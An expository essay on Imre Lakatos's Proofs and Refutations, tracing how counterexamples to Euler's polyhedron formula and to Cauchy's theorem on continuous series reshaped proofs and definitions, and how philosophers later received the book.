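# Lakatos's Proofs and Refutations: how counterexamples reshape conjectures

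## Euler's formula, Cauchy's proof and Lakatos's aim

*Proofs and Refutations*, by Imre Lakatos (1922–1974), is a philosophical dialogue about how mathematics grows. A teacher and his pupils discuss a formula about polyhedra (roughly, solids with flat faces, such as cubes and pyramids) and one proof of it. The pupils find cases in which the proof fails, then cases in which the formula itself fails. As they argue over these cases, they change the proof, the theorem and the meaning of the word "polyhedron". Lakatos thought that a good deal of mathematics develops this way, with mathematicians making a guess, trying to prove it, and using whatever goes wrong to make a better guess.

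Lakatos left Hungary in 1956, after Soviet tanks crushed the uprising, and wrote a doctoral thesis at King's College, Cambridge. In 1960 he moved to the London School of Economics (LSE), where he became Professor of Logic, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Imre Lakatos* (2016). He wrote the first version of the dialogue in 1958–59 and included another in the thesis, which he dated 1961. The *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* then published the dialogue in four parts, beginning with *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (1963) and ending in 1964. Lakatos planned to turn it into a book, and by 1966 he had a nearly finished manuscript of about 400 pages. He then turned to the philosophy of science, expecting to spend a couple of months on it, and never finished the book, according to Rédei's *George Polya's reaction to Imre Lakatos' 'Proofs and Refutations'*,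 a study of letters in the LSE archive.

Two of Lakatos's students, John Worrall and Elie Zahar, edited *Proofs and Refutations* (1976) after his death. They left the dialogue almost untouched and added material from his thesis, including a second case study, on limits of continuous functions. They hoped this would answer mathematicians who suspected that the method suited only polyhedra, where counterexamples are easy to picture.

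### The formula

Euler's formula is the claim that V − E + F = 2 for a polyhedron with V vertices (corners), E edges and F faces. A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A square-based pyramid has 5 vertices, 8 edges and 5 faces, and 5 − 8 + 5 = 2.

Leonhard Euler announced the formula in a letter to his friend Christian Goldbach on 14 November 1750, as Brasselet and Nguyễn relate in *An Elementary Proof of Euler's Formula Using Cauchy's Method* (2020). René Descartes had come very close a century earlier. He proved that the angles of all the faces of a convex polyhedron (one without dents or holes) add up to 2(V − 2)π. The angles of a polygon with k sides add up to (k − 2)π. Adding this up over all the faces counts every edge twice, so the total is also (2E − 2F)π. Equating the two totals gives Euler's formula.

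Some of Descartes's papers are lost, so nobody knows whether he took that last step. Lakatos thought he had not, because the formula required the concept of an edge and Descartes still thought in terms of angles and faces. Euler treated the edge of a solid as a thing in its own right and coined a term for it, *acies*, because the existing word, *latus*, meant the side of a polygon.

Euler's own proof, which cut the solid down corner by corner, had gaps. Adrien-Marie Legendre gave the first correct proof for convex polyhedra in 1794, using geometry. Augustin-Louis Cauchy presented a new proof in Paris in February 1811, which was printed in 1813. Cauchy's argument uses only counting and deformation, not lengths or angles, so it looked as if it might cover far more than convex solids. Lakatos's class takes up the bold conjecture that the formula holds for all polyhedra.

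### Cauchy's proof in three steps

The Teacher in the dialogue presents Cauchy's idea as an experiment with a rubber sheet.

First, we imagine the polyhedron as hollow, with a skin of thin rubber. We cut out one face and stretch the rest flat on the blackboard. Stretching may bend the edges and change the shapes of the faces, but it doesn't change the number of vertices, edges or faces. Cutting out the one face lowers V − E + F by 1, so to prove that it is 2 for the polyhedron, it is enough to show that it is 1 for the flat network.

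The second step is to draw diagonals across any face that is not yet a triangle, until only triangles remain. Each diagonal joins two existing vertices, so V stays the same. It adds one edge and cuts one face into two, so the extra edge and the extra face cancel in V − E + F.

The third step removes the triangles one at a time. Removing a triangle with one edge on the outer rim of the network takes away that edge and one face, which again cancel. Removing a triangle with two edges on the rim takes away those two edges, the vertex between them and one face. V and F together fall by 2 and E falls by 2, so the count does not change. The last triangle has a count of 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. Since the count never changed along the way, the flat network also had a count of 1, and the polyhedron had a count of 2.

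For the cube the numbers run as follows.

| Stage | V | E | F | V − E + F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| One face cut out, the rest stretched flat | 8 | 12 | 5 | 1 |
| A diagonal drawn in each of the five squares | 8 | 17 | 10 | 1 |
| Last triangle | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Reducing the ten triangles to one takes nine removals. Five of these must each remove a vertex and two edges, since the network goes from 8 vertices to 3. The other four each remove a single edge. Together they remove 14 of the 17 edges, leaving the 3 edges of the last triangle.

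One pupil, Delta, is satisfied and wants to call the formula a theorem. Three others each doubt a step. Their doubts pick out the three lemmas of the proof, a lemma being a step that a proof relies on:

1. After the loss of one face, the rest of any polyhedron will stretch flat.
2. Every new diagonal produces exactly one new face.
3. Removing a triangle always takes away either one edge, or two edges and a vertex, and the process ends with a single triangle.

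### A counterexample to the proof that leaves the formula standing

The pupil Gamma attacks the third lemma by removing a triangle from the middle of the flattened, triangulated cube, like a piece from a jigsaw puzzle. All the triangle's edges also belong to neighbouring triangles, so its edges and vertices stay and only the face is lost. The count drops from 1 to 8 − 17 + 9 = 0, so the lemma is false. Six of the cube's ten triangles are interior ones like this. Gamma adds that the same method works on every polyhedron except the tetrahedron, the pyramid with four triangular faces, because every triangle in its flat network has an edge on the rim.

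Yet the cube satisfies Euler's formula. Lakatos therefore has the Teacher distinguish local from global counterexamples. A local counterexample refutes a lemma of the proof, whether or not it also refutes the conjecture. A global counterexample refutes the conjecture itself, here a polyhedron for which V − E + F is not 2. The cube with its interior triangle is a local but not a global counterexample, so it shows a flaw in the proof without showing that the conjecture is false.

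The Teacher adds one word to the instruction, so that it now says to remove *boundary* triangles one by one. Gamma finds a counterexample to this too. He removes the cube's triangles from the rim in an order he chooses, and when he takes the eighth, two edges vanish but no vertex does, because the corner where those edges meet also belongs to another remaining triangle. This leaves two separate triangles, with 6 vertices, 6 edges and 2 faces, so the count rises to 2. The Teacher could say that by "boundary triangle" he had always meant one whose removal leaves the network in one piece, but he thinks it would be dishonest to change his meaning without saying so. He instead proposes a third version, which claims that the triangles can be removed in some order that keeps the count unchanged until the last one.

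This version is true, but the pupil Kappa sees a drawback. Anybody could follow the instructions in the first two versions, whereas in the third we learn that a suitable order exists but not how to find it. The list of lemmas has improved, but part of the experiment has disappeared. According to Lakatos, Cauchy assumed that finding a suitable triangle at each stage was trivial. Lakatos credits the first proof that the right order exists to H. Reichardt in 1941, 130 years after Cauchy's talk.

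Eppstein gives the missing argument, which is short, in *Euler's Formula, Proof 13*. He considers triangulated networks in which one can walk between any two interior points without touching the outer boundary. He shows that any such network with two or more triangles has at least two boundary triangles that are safe to remove, meaning that what remains is a network of the same kind or a single triangle. Triangles can therefore be removed safely until only one is left. The proof is by induction on the number of triangles. If removing a boundary triangle would cut the network in two, each piece is either a single triangle, which is safe to remove, or a smaller network that by induction has two safe triangles, at least one of which is also safe in the whole network.

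One simpler published rule is to prefer, whenever possible, the removal that takes two edges and a vertex. Brasselet and Nguyễn built a network that can break apart even when a person follows this rule at every step. Gamma's objection therefore found a real gap in Cauchy's reasoning, but later mathematicians could fill it, and the objection never threatened the formula.

### What a proof is for

When the three pupils ask the Teacher whether he is sure of his lemmas, he answers that of course he is not. Alpha protests that the class is now worse off, with three conjectures instead of one. The Teacher's reply is the central idea of the book. He proposes to use "proof" for a thought experiment that splits a conjecture into parts, its lemmas, and so connects it with another body of knowledge. Cauchy's proof turned a claim about solids into claims about rubber sheets, which Euler had never imagined.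 Critics now have more assumptions to challenge, and a successful criticism can show which one was wrong.

Currie (1979), in *Lakatos's Philosophy of Mathematics*, points out that Alpha left out one conjecture, namely that the lemmas together imply the conclusion. This can also be false. Currie also warns against treating an informal proof as a formal proof with some lines left out, as many people do. Lakatos thought that this was like treating a child as a miniature adult. In a young field, nobody yet has the fixed definitions and axioms needed to fill in the missing lines, and informal proofs are part of how mathematicians arrive at those definitions and axioms.

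A person can therefore "prove", in the Teacher's sense, something false. This usage is strange, and the Teacher admits that the traditional name is a bit misleading. But it gives him a reason to keep a proof after a counterexample turns up, since the proof may still help to show what the true theorem should be.

Lakatos was writing against a view he called formalism. The word usually refers to David Hilbert's programme, which treated mathematical theories as systems of symbols with exact rules. Lakatos used it for any philosophy that identifies mathematics with its formalised versions, where a proof is a sequence of correctly built formulas. He therefore also counted Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, who tried to derive mathematics from logic, as formalists. He complained that this view excludes most of what people have always called mathematics. Newton's calculus, for example, would not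 have counted as mathematics until logicians formalised it centuries later.

His second complaint was about discovery. He argued that inside a formal system, people can find things out only by running a mechanical procedure or by guessing and hoping to be lucky. Working mathematicians do something else, which he described as "neither mechanical nor irrational". In Gamma's exchange with the Teacher, for example, no algorithm produced the word "boundary", but it was not a blind guess either, because the interior triangle had shown what was wrong. Lakatos did not deny that formal methods are useful, and he granted that some questions about a theory make sense only after somebody has formalised it. He compared this to anatomy, where researchers can learn things from a dead body that they cannot learn from a living one. He objected to people who conclude from this that mathematics is the study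 of formal systems.

### Three sources and a classroom

In his thesis Lakatos named three "apparently quite incompatible" sources for these ideas: the mathematician George Pólya, the philosopher of science Karl Popper, and G. W. F. Hegel.

Pólya had revived heuristic, the study of how people solve problems. Lakatos translated Pólya's *How to Solve It* into Hungarian before emigrating, and Pólya suggested Euler's formula to him as a case to study. Pólya had written about the formula, but only about how one might guess it and test it on examples. Lakatos says in a footnote that his discussion begins where Pólya's stops, with the proof.

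Lakatos took from Popper the view that knowledge grows by bold guesses and attempts to refute them. Popper applied this to empirical science but made an exception for mathematics, which Lakatos considered a mistake. Lakatos also disagreed with Popper's view that a refuted conjecture should be abandoned. Gamma, who represents that view in the dialogue, wants to give up at the first global counterexample, but the Teacher does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore calls Lakatos a dissident Popperian even at this early stage.

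Hegel's contribution is harder to pin down, since Lakatos never spelled it out. It involves dialectic, the idea that thought advances through conflict between opposed positions and that concepts change in the process. Hegel denied that mathematics could develop like this. He called its propositions rigid and dead, and thought that the steps of a proof reveal the mathematician's ingenuity rather than anything about the subject. *Lakatos' Mathematical Hegelianism* argues that Hegel was wrong to assume that mathematics consists only of deducing theorems from axioms. Lakatos agreed with Hegel that the axioms and definitions need justification from outside the deduction. But he thought mathematicians supply it themselves, by arguing over counterexamples, and he did not expect the argument to end in certainty.

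A dialogue suits this view better than a treatise because the reader sees each definition introduced in response to a difficulty. The pupils are named after Greek letters, and many of them express the views of historical mathematicians, sometimes quoting them directly. When Sigma says at the start that he has no strict proof but that so many cases leave no doubt, he is quoting Euler. Delta's confidence after the proof comes from Ernest de Jonquières, who wrote in 1890 that all indecision should have ended in 1811. The Teacher's remark that a "trifling observation" was enough to correct the proof comes from Simon Lhuilier, who used the phrase in 1812–13 when correcting a proof by Euler.

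Lakatos called the classroom story a "distilled" history and put the documented history in the footnotes, which he wanted people to read as part of the essay. The two sometimes differ. The pupils question all three lemmas as soon as they hear the proof, and Lakatos remarks in a footnote that the class is rather advanced, since these questions had not occurred to Cauchy or to many other excellent mathematicians of his century. Elsewhere a pupil makes a false historical claim. Lakatos acknowledges this in a note but tells the reader not to worry, saying that real history is often a caricature of its rational reconstructions.

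## How the dialogue answers each counterexample

Gamma's jigsaw piece refuted one lemma of Cauchy's proof but not Euler's formula. Alpha then offers a counterexample to the formula itself, a cube with a smaller cube-shaped cavity inside it. The surface of this hollow cube consists of two separate cubes, so the numbers of vertices, edges and faces all double, and V − E + F is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4 instead of 2. The hollow cube also refutes the first lemma, because removing one face leaves the other cube intact, and an intact cube can't be stretched flat.

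Lakatos took the example from Simon Lhuilier, who published it in 1812–13. Lhuilier got the idea from a friend's mineral collection, in which some opaque crystals sat inside transparent ones.

### Surrender and monster-barring

Gamma wants the class to surrender, dropping the formula and its proof and trying something else, because he thinks one counterexample refutes a conjecture as well as ten do. The Teacher agrees that the conjecture is in trouble but wants to keep the proof, remarking that Columbus never reached India but discovered something interesting. If the class gave up, it would never find out why the formula works for a cube and not for a hollow one.

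Delta defends the conjecture, arguing that the proof has settled the matter and so the hollow cube cannot be a polyhedron. This is monster-barring, which means rejecting a counterexample by redefining a term so that the case no longer falls under the conjecture. Gamma has been using a definition much like Legendre's of 1794, on which a polyhedron is a solid whose surface consists of polygonal faces. Delta instead defines a polyhedron as a *surface* consisting of polygons, so the hollow cube counts as two polyhedra, one inside the other, and each satisfies the formula.

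Alpha replies with two tetrahedra that share an edge. Apart, they have 8 vertices, 12 edges and 8 faces. Sharing an edge merges two pairs of vertices and one pair of edges, so V − E + F = 6 − 11 + 8 = 3. Two tetrahedra that touch only at a vertex also give 3, from 7 − 12 + 8. Both surfaces are in one piece, so Delta needs a new definition. He requires exactly two polygons to meet at every edge, which excludes the first pair because four faces meet at the shared edge. He also requires a route from any polygon to any other that never passes through a vertex, which excludes the second pair. August Möbius introduced this definition in 1865 to exclude these cases. Lakatos complains that later textbooks reprinted it without explaining its purpose.

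Alpha sarcastically asks why Delta doesn't simply define a polyhedron as a system of polygons for which V − E + F = 2. The mathematician Richard Baltzer had seriously proposed much the same thing in 1860. Under this definition, nobody could refute the formula, and there would be no reason to study it. The Teacher objects that Delta's definitions are ad hoc, since each one removes only the latest counterexample. Delta never goes back to the proof to see which step the counterexample breaks.

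### Exception-barring

Beta prefers to call the awkward cases "exceptions" because "monsters" suggests that they don't deserve study. Exception-barring keeps the conjecture but either excludes these cases or restricts it to a domain thought to be safe, and Beta tries both.

Beta begins by listing exceptions, claiming that the formula holds for all polyhedra without cavities or tunnels. When the Teacher reminds him of the joined tetrahedra, he adds "multiple structure" to the list. But he has not shown that the list is complete. Lhuilier and his editor, Joseph Gergonne, were sure that Lhuilier's own list of exceptions was complete, but both had missed the joined tetrahedra, which Friedrich Hessel described twenty years later.

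Beta then retreats to convex polyhedra and declares that he has a theorem. The formula is true of them, but the Teacher suspects that Beta has retreated too far, and a dented cube supports him. Pressing a shallow pyramid-shaped dent into one face of a cube adds one vertex and four edges and replaces one face with four. The dented cube is not convex, yet 9 − 16 + 9 = 2. Beta arrived at convexity by looking at which examples had worked, and Cauchy's argument never depends on it, so Beta's theorem comes without an explanation of why it is true.

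### Monster-adjustment

Gamma has meanwhile produced a star polyhedron that Johannes Kepler named the urchin. It has twelve spikes, and Gamma sees its faces as twelve five-pointed stars that pass through one another. Each star has five edges and shares each edge with one other star, so there are 30 edges. The tips of the spikes are the 12 vertices, so V − E + F = 12 − 30 + 12 = −6. Delta objects that the edges of a real polygon meet only at its vertices. Gamma answers that if we lift one edge of the star slightly off the page, the crossings disappear.

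Rho offers a third reaction, monster-adjustment, which redescribes a counterexample so that it satisfies the conjecture. He sees the solid as a dodecahedron (a solid with twelve pentagonal faces) with a five-sided pyramid on each face, rather than as a solid with star-shaped faces. On this reading it has 60 triangular faces, 90 edges, and 32 vertices, of which 12 are tips and 20 are the corners where the pyramids meet. Vertices minus edges plus faces is then 32 − 90 + 60 = 2, as the conjecture requires.

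Both counts are correct. Alpha accepts both descriptions, but one of them still refutes the formula, and Rho rejects that one only because it does. Lakatos found a real mathematician who changed his mind in this way. In 1809 Louis Poinsot reported that the formula fails for the urchin. In 1858 he wrote that it holds for every polyhedron, including star polyhedra, in a paper that opens by reducing all polyhedra to ones with triangular faces. Someone who always picks the description that saves the formula will never ask the fruitful question of what sort of surface has V − E + F = −6.

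### Lemma-incorporation

The Teacher's method, lemma-incorporation, is to find the lemma that a counterexample violates and make that lemma a condition of the theorem. He applies it to Alpha's picture frame, a rectangular frame made of four bars that meet at slanted corners. Each bar has four long faces and four long edges. Each corner has four vertices and four edges that run around the joint. The frame therefore has 16 vertices, 32 edges and 16 faces, so vertices minus edges plus faces is 16 − 32 + 16 = 0.

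Delta has already tried to exclude the picture frame with a definition about plane cross-sections, but the Teacher turns to the proof. If we cut one face out of a rubber picture frame, the tunnel through the middle prevents us from stretching the rest flat, so the frame violates the first lemma. Alpha adds that the polyhedra we can stretch flat in this way are exactly those we could inflate into a ball, whereas the frame would inflate into a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. The Teacher calls a polyhedron *simple* if it can be stretched flat after losing a face, and he restricts the conjecture to simple polyhedra. This restriction also excludes the hollow cube, the joined tetrahedra and the urchin made of stars.

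Alpha soon refutes the improved version with the crested cube, a small cube on the middle of the top face of a larger one. Separately, the two cubes have 16 vertices, 24 edges and 12 faces in total. Joining them removes the underside of the small cube and turns the top of the large one into a square ring, which leaves 11 faces, and 16 − 24 + 11 = 3. The crested cube is simple and has no cavity, tunnel or multiple structure, so Beta's list would not have excluded it either.

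This time the fault is in the second lemma. If we draw a diagonal from the inner square of the ring to the outer one, the ring stays in one piece. We have added an edge without adding a face, and only a second cut will divide the ring. Beta proposes to restrict the theorem to polyhedra with triangular faces. The Teacher tells him that he has picked out the wrong lemma, which he blames on a lack of careful proof analysis, the search through a proof for the assumptions on which its conclusion depends. The lemma that failed was that any diagonal cuts a face in two. The Teacher calls faces of this kind *simply connected*, and the theorem becomes:

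For every simple polyhedron whose faces are all simply connected, V − E + F = 2.

Delta, who now accepts the method, asks why the third lemma isn't also a condition. Epsilon can prove that adding it would change nothing, since every simple polyhedron has a safe order for removing the triangles.

"Simple" is a proof-generated concept, which means it is defined by what a proof turned out to need rather than by prior usage. Unlike convexity, it explains the exceptions. A tunnel, for example, matters because it prevents the stretching the proof requires.

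Currie describes the responses as successively more sophisticated, but the last two are more alike than they first appear. Beta points out that the best exception-barrers also study the proof. They may start with convex polyhedra, find a proof, notice that the proof never uses convexity, and replace that condition with the ones it does use. The Teacher has no objection to this method, which reaches the same theorem as his own but goes through a series of cautious, true statements instead of bold, false ones.

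### The cylinder and the hidden lemmas

Gamma now claims that an ordinary cylinder refutes the theorem. It has three faces (the top, the bottom and the curved jacket), two circular edges and no vertices, so 0 − 2 + 3 = 1. Alpha dismisses it as a joke. Gamma points out that Alpha had not minded the urchin, which was almost as odd, when he was attacking the conjecture instead of defending a theorem.

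The cylinder seems to meet both conditions. If we remove the bottom, the rest stretches flat. A diagonal joins two vertices that are not neighbours, and a cylinder has no vertices, so it has no diagonals. In the usual logic, it is therefore true that all its diagonals cut a face in two, because none fails to. The cylinder is thus a global counterexample that appears to violate no lemma. If the lemmas implied the formula, no such case could exist, so some assumption must be missing from the list.

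Alpha rereads the proof and finds two hidden lemmas, or steps the proof uses without stating them. The first is that the network stays in one piece whichever face we remove, but removing a cylinder's jacket leaves two separate discs. The second is that diagonals can divide every non-triangular face into triangles, but a disc without vertices has no diagonals. The cylinder violates both lemmas, so it is a local counterexample after all.

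Alpha insists that the two lemmas the cylinder violates were in the proof from the start and that everybody had understood them. Theta reminds him that he used to ridicule Delta for finding a "hidden" clause in his definitions after every refutation. Gamma argues, more plausibly, that nobody had consciously assumed the lemmas, because nobody had imagined they could be false before the cylinder turned up. He proposes to state them openly as new conditions.

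Lambda generalizes this into the principle that every global counterexample should also be a local one. If it is not, the proof analysis needs another lemma. Gamma thinks any lemma the cylinder violates would do. Lambda replies that "all polyhedra have at least 17 edges" would then do, though it has nothing to do with the argument. The new lemma has to come from the proof. Under Lambda's rules, mathematicians should try to prove and refute a conjecture at the same time, and check whether each local counterexample is also global. They should answer each global counterexample by adding a condition, never by calling it a monster.

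Alpha worries that stranger and stranger cases will keep forcing longer and longer theorems, without end. Lambda trusts that the refutations will eventually run out, but the class does not settle the point.

### A theorem that covers too little

Omega raises the opposite worry. Every new condition makes the theorem safer but leaves fewer polyhedra for it to cover. Gamma's interior triangle refuted a lemma, and if the Teacher had made that lemma a condition, the theorem would have applied only to the tetrahedron. The Teacher replaced the lemma instead, and Omega's rule is to do the same for every counterexample that is local but not global. He adds that sometimes the better lemma requires an entirely new proof.

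His example is a proof by Gergonne. We make one face of the polyhedron transparent and look in through it, so that all the other faces appear as a flat network. The rest of the argument is much like Cauchy's. The proof works only if some face gives a view of the whole interior, and many badly dented polyhedra have no such face even though they satisfy the formula. Cauchy's stretching covers them, so his proof is the deeper of the two in Omega's sense. Beta concludes that we should not speak of different proofs of Euler's theorem, because each proof establishes a different theorem.

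Cauchy's proof also leaves true cases unexplained. A picture frame with a flat front and a flat back, each a single ring-shaped face, has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 10 faces (the original article mistakenly prints 8), so 16 − 24 + 10 = 2. It violates both conditions of the theorem but still satisfies the formula. So does another of Kepler's star polyhedra, the great stellated dodecahedron, with 20 − 30 + 12 = 2. Omega wants a final theorem whose conditions hold for all the polyhedra that satisfy the formula and for no others. The Teacher thinks this is a fine aim but not a reason to throw away proofs that fall short of it.

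Zeta suggests that the class has been asking too narrow a question. The original problem was how V, E and F are related in any polyhedron, and the class focused on V − E + F = 2 only because it met that case first. He takes two polyhedra that satisfy this formula, so that their combined value is 4, and pastes them together face to face. The two faces that meet disappear, and the edges and vertices around them merge in equal numbers, so the value falls to 2. If he pastes the polyhedra together at two separate places, four faces disappear, and the result is a picture frame with a value of 0. Pasting on a third polyhedron at two places gives −2, and in general n polyhedra joined in this way give 2 − 2(n − 1).

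Each simple ring-shaped face adds 1 to this value. The flat frame therefore has a value of 0 + 2 = 2, and the crested cube has 2 + 1 = 3. (Lakatos gives 1 for the crested cube here, contradicting his own earlier count.) Nobody now has to exclude the picture frame, because the proof that predicts its value also shows how to build it. Zeta's rule is to look for a deeper theorem that the old counterexamples no longer contradict.

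### Did anybody refute the original conjecture?

Late in the discussion, a pupil called Pi defends Delta, whom everybody has accused of narrowing the word "polyhedron" to save the formula. Pi says that the critics widened it. In Pi's account, the early investigators had in mind convex solids and a few mildly dented ones, and for those the conjecture was true and the proof had no flaw. Legendre's definition happened to cover far more than he intended, and the critics took advantage of this through concept-stretching, extending the term to new objects and then showing that the old claim fails for them. Pi's history is not quite right, since Kepler had described star polyhedra in 1619, but mathematicians had forgotten them until Poinsot rediscovered them.

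On this account, nobody refuted what Euler's contemporaries meant. Gamma accepts that but thinks the conjecture was more interesting to refute once "polyhedron" had been given a broader meaning. If Delta had won the argument, Cauchy's proof would have looked perfect, and nobody would have noticed that it depends on being able to stretch the polyhedron flat after removing a face.

Pi also denies that lemma-incorporation merely narrows the original concept. Euler would not have called a globe with a political map on it a polyhedron, yet Cauchy's argument works on it, provided that no country forms a ring around another. The theorem is therefore about stretchable objects of all kinds, and the crystal-like solids of the original conjecture no longer have a special role. Delta also deserves some credit, because although he first defined a polyhedron as a surface as an ad hoc way to exclude the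 hollow cube, Cauchy's proof does treat polyhedra as surfaces, and later mathematicians adopted the definition for that reason.

The sceptical pupil Kappa warns that if critics may stretch any word, they can refute anything. He stretches the word "stretching" itself to allow an edge to split in two, which makes the joined tetrahedra simple. He even attacks 2 + 2 = 4 by arguing that two articles weighing two pounds each, delivered in a one-pound box, make a five-pound parcel. Theta answers by holding some terms fixed, above all logical ones such as "all". If no reinterpretation of the remaining terms can make a statement false, it is logically true. This answers Kappa only if people can agree on which terms to fix, and the first chapter leaves that question open.

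### Poincaré's proof and surfaces with holes

Before the class breaks up, Epsilon hands the Teacher a note with a proof that also covers the great stellated dodecahedron. The proof, Henri Poincaré's from the 1890s, replaces the rubber sheet with algebra. Lakatos discusses it in the book's second chapter, which comes from his thesis.

We treat any collection of edges or faces as a sum in which whatever appears twice cancels. The boundary of a face is the set of edges around it. If we add the boundaries of two neighbouring faces, their common edge appears twice and cancels, leaving the outline of the pair. The boundary of an edge is its two end vertices. A circuit is a collection of edges whose boundaries add up to zero, such as the outline of a face.

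In modern terms, the argument is a count of independent circuits, where no circuit is a sum of others. It takes V − 1 edges to connect all the vertices without closing a loop. Each of the other E − V + 1 edges then completes one new circuit, and every circuit is a sum of these. The faces have F outlines, but these add up to zero because every edge belongs to two faces, so only F − 1 of them are independent. If every circuit is the outline of some collection of faces, the two numbers must be equal, as they are for the cube, where both are 5. Then E − V + 1 = F − 1, which is Euler's formula.

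The condition that every circuit is an outline now replaces the condition that the polyhedron is "simple". The picture frame with slanted corners has 32 − 16 + 1 = 17 independent circuits but only 15 independent outlines. The difference comes from two loops, one around the whole frame and one around one of its bars, neither of which encloses any set of faces.

Each further hole adds two more such loops. For a closed orientable surface (one with no rim and with two distinct sides) that has g holes, the formula is therefore V − E + F = 2 − 2g, provided that every face is a single patch with no holes in it. A sphere has g = 0 and a torus has g = 1. Zeta's formula is the same, with n − 1 in place of g. Bağçe and Başkent (2009), in *An Examination of Counterexamples in Proofs and Refutations*, use the formula in g to restate Lakatos's cases in the language of topology, the study of properties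 that survive stretching and bending.

The formula also accounts for the star polyhedra. The twelve stars of the great stellated dodecahedron fit together in the same pattern as the twelve pentagons of an ordinary dodecahedron, so g = 0 and the value is 2. The stars of the urchin instead form a surface with four holes, so the value is 2 − 8 = −6. Gamma's count was therefore right, and the case Rho had been explaining away fits the formula.

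### The method in seven stages

Bağçe and Başkent reproduce the philosopher David Corfield's version of Lakatos's numbered summary of the method. Its fifth and sixth stages go beyond polyhedra, because mathematicians may have relied on a faulty lemma or the refuted conjecture in other work.

1. Somebody puts forward a primitive conjecture.
2. Somebody offers a rough proof, which splits the conjecture into lemmas.
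3. Global counterexamples appear.
4. Mathematicians re-examine the proof and find the guilty lemma, which may have been hidden or misidentified.
5. They look through the proofs of other theorems to see whether the same lemma occurs there.
6. They check the accepted consequences of the conjecture that has now failed.
7. The counterexamples turn into new examples, and new fields of inquiry open up.

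## How philosophers and mathematicians received the book, 1976 to 2026

Lakatos described these stages as a simple pattern in the growth of informal mathematics. His readers have since argued about whether mathematics generally grows this way and whether its theorems always remain fallible, as he believed. Polyhedra might be a special case, so the claim that the pattern is general depends heavily on the book's second case study.

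### A theorem about continuous functions

The second case also begins with Cauchy, who stated in an 1821 textbook that if a series of continuous functions converges, its sum is continuous too. A continuous function is, roughly, one whose graph has no jumps. A series converges if its running total approaches a definite value at every point.

His proof, in modern notation, splits the sum S(x) into the total of the first n terms, sₙ(x), and the remainder, rₙ(x). We want to show that S barely changes between x and a nearby point x + h. sₙ barely changes, because a finite sum of continuous functions is continuous. The remainder is tiny at both points if n is large enough, because the series converges. So S barely changes too.

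In 1826 Niels Henrik Abel pointed to the series sin φ − ½ sin 2φ + ⅓ sin 3φ − …, which converges everywhere and has only continuous terms. Its sum is φ/2 for every φ between −π and π. At π every term is zero, so the sum jumps from nearly π/2 to 0. Mathematicians call such sums of sines and cosines Fourier series, after Joseph Fourier, who was using series whose sums have jumps before Cauchy's textbook appeared.

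Like the cylinder in the dialogue, Abel's series is a global counterexample that seems to violate no lemma. Abel responded with exception-barring. He proposed to state such theorems only for functions that can be written as power series (sums of multiples of x, x², x³ and so on). Currie points out that this restriction was too drastic, because it left out many functions for which the theorem holds.

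Philipp Ludwig von Seidel found a hidden lemma in Cauchy's proof in 1847. The proof needed a single value of n that makes the remainder tiny at x and at all the points near x, but convergence only guarantees a suitable n for each point separately. In Abel's series, at a point 0.001 short of π, the full sum is about 1.57, but the first hundred terms add up to only about 0.10. Ten thousand terms add up to about 1.66 there, but at a point a hundred times nearer to π they again give only about 0.10. However many terms we take, there are points near π where the remainder is still large.

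Cauchy's proof works if we add the missing condition, uniform convergence. A series converges uniformly on an interval if, for every margin of error ε > 0, there is a number N such that |rₙ(x)| < ε for all n ≥ N and for all x in the interval. We can then fix n first, so that the two remainders together contribute less than 2ε, and choose h afterwards.

Currie is slightly too generous when he suggests that Seidel separated exactly the cases where the theorem holds from those where it does not. The functions xⁿ − x²ⁿ, for x from 0 to 1, tend to 0 at every point, so their limit is continuous. Yet each of them reaches ¼ somewhere, so the convergence isn't uniform. Seidel's condition of uniform convergence is therefore sufficient but not necessary for the limit to be continuous, and Omega would have objected to it as he did to Cauchy's theorem on polyhedra.

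Lakatos thought that Seidel had discovered the method of proofs and refutations. He blamed the 26-year delay on a "Euclidean" picture of mathematics, in which truths are deduced from clear first principles and nobody expects to find a fault in a proof. He later doubted that Cauchy had made a mistake at all. In the essay *Cauchy and the Continuum*, published in 1978, he drew on Abraham Robinson's modern theory of infinitely small quantities. If Cauchy's line included points infinitely close to π, a series had to converge at those points too for the theorem to apply, and Abel's series does not. On this reading the theorem was true as Cauchy meant it, much as Pi said of the original conjecture about polyhedra.

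### Does mathematics generally grow this way?

In *The Logic of Mathematical Discovery vs. the Logical Structure of Mathematics* (1978), the logician Solomon Feferman accepted that Lakatos had described a real pattern of mathematical growth but thought he had mistaken it for the whole. Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime number, for example, has stood for over two thousand years without a counterexample to reshape it. Feferman also defended formal logic, which helps explain the structure of the mathematics we end up with, however people arrived at it.

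Currie also finds no explanation in the book of how Archimedes, Euler and Gauss managed without the method of proofs and refutations, if mathematicians discovered it only in the 1840s. He notes that Lakatos discusses an older method elsewhere, analysis-synthesis, in which we deduce consequences from a conjecture until we reach something known to be true and then try to reverse the steps. This can lead to a proof if the conjecture is true, but it gives no hint about how to improve a false one.

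In a blog post, *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist*, Corfield (2009) agrees with Lakatos that mathematicians can have good reasons for changing which concepts they treat as central. His "main problem" is Lakatos's claim that these changes happen through proofs and refutations. Corfield and other contributors to the blog had spent a long time discussing how to generalise the idea of a smooth space, and he thought that describing those discussions as a search for counterexamples and guilty lemmas would not do them justice. Lakatos also does not explain how concepts change in a theory that already has axioms.

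Corfield prefers the mathematician Yuri Manin's account of how definitions develop. One mathematician turns a geometric picture into a formal definition, and others spend years working out what follows from it. This improves their intuition until they can see what the definition misses, and the cycle begins again. Manin's cycle doesn't need a refutation, because a definition can be too narrow without making any theorem false. Corfield doubts that any simple set of techniques describes what mathematicians do, though he shares Lakatos's enthusiasm for dialogue.

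Werndl (2009), in *Justifying Definitions in Mathematics*, tested Lakatos's claim about proof-generated concepts on ergodic theory, which studies the long-run behaviour of systems that evolve by fixed rules. Critics had said that Lakatos's claims fit only older mathematics, and ergodic theory dates from the 1930s. She examined the reasons that papers and textbooks give for the field's main definitions of randomness, and found that only one, Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy, was proof-generated.

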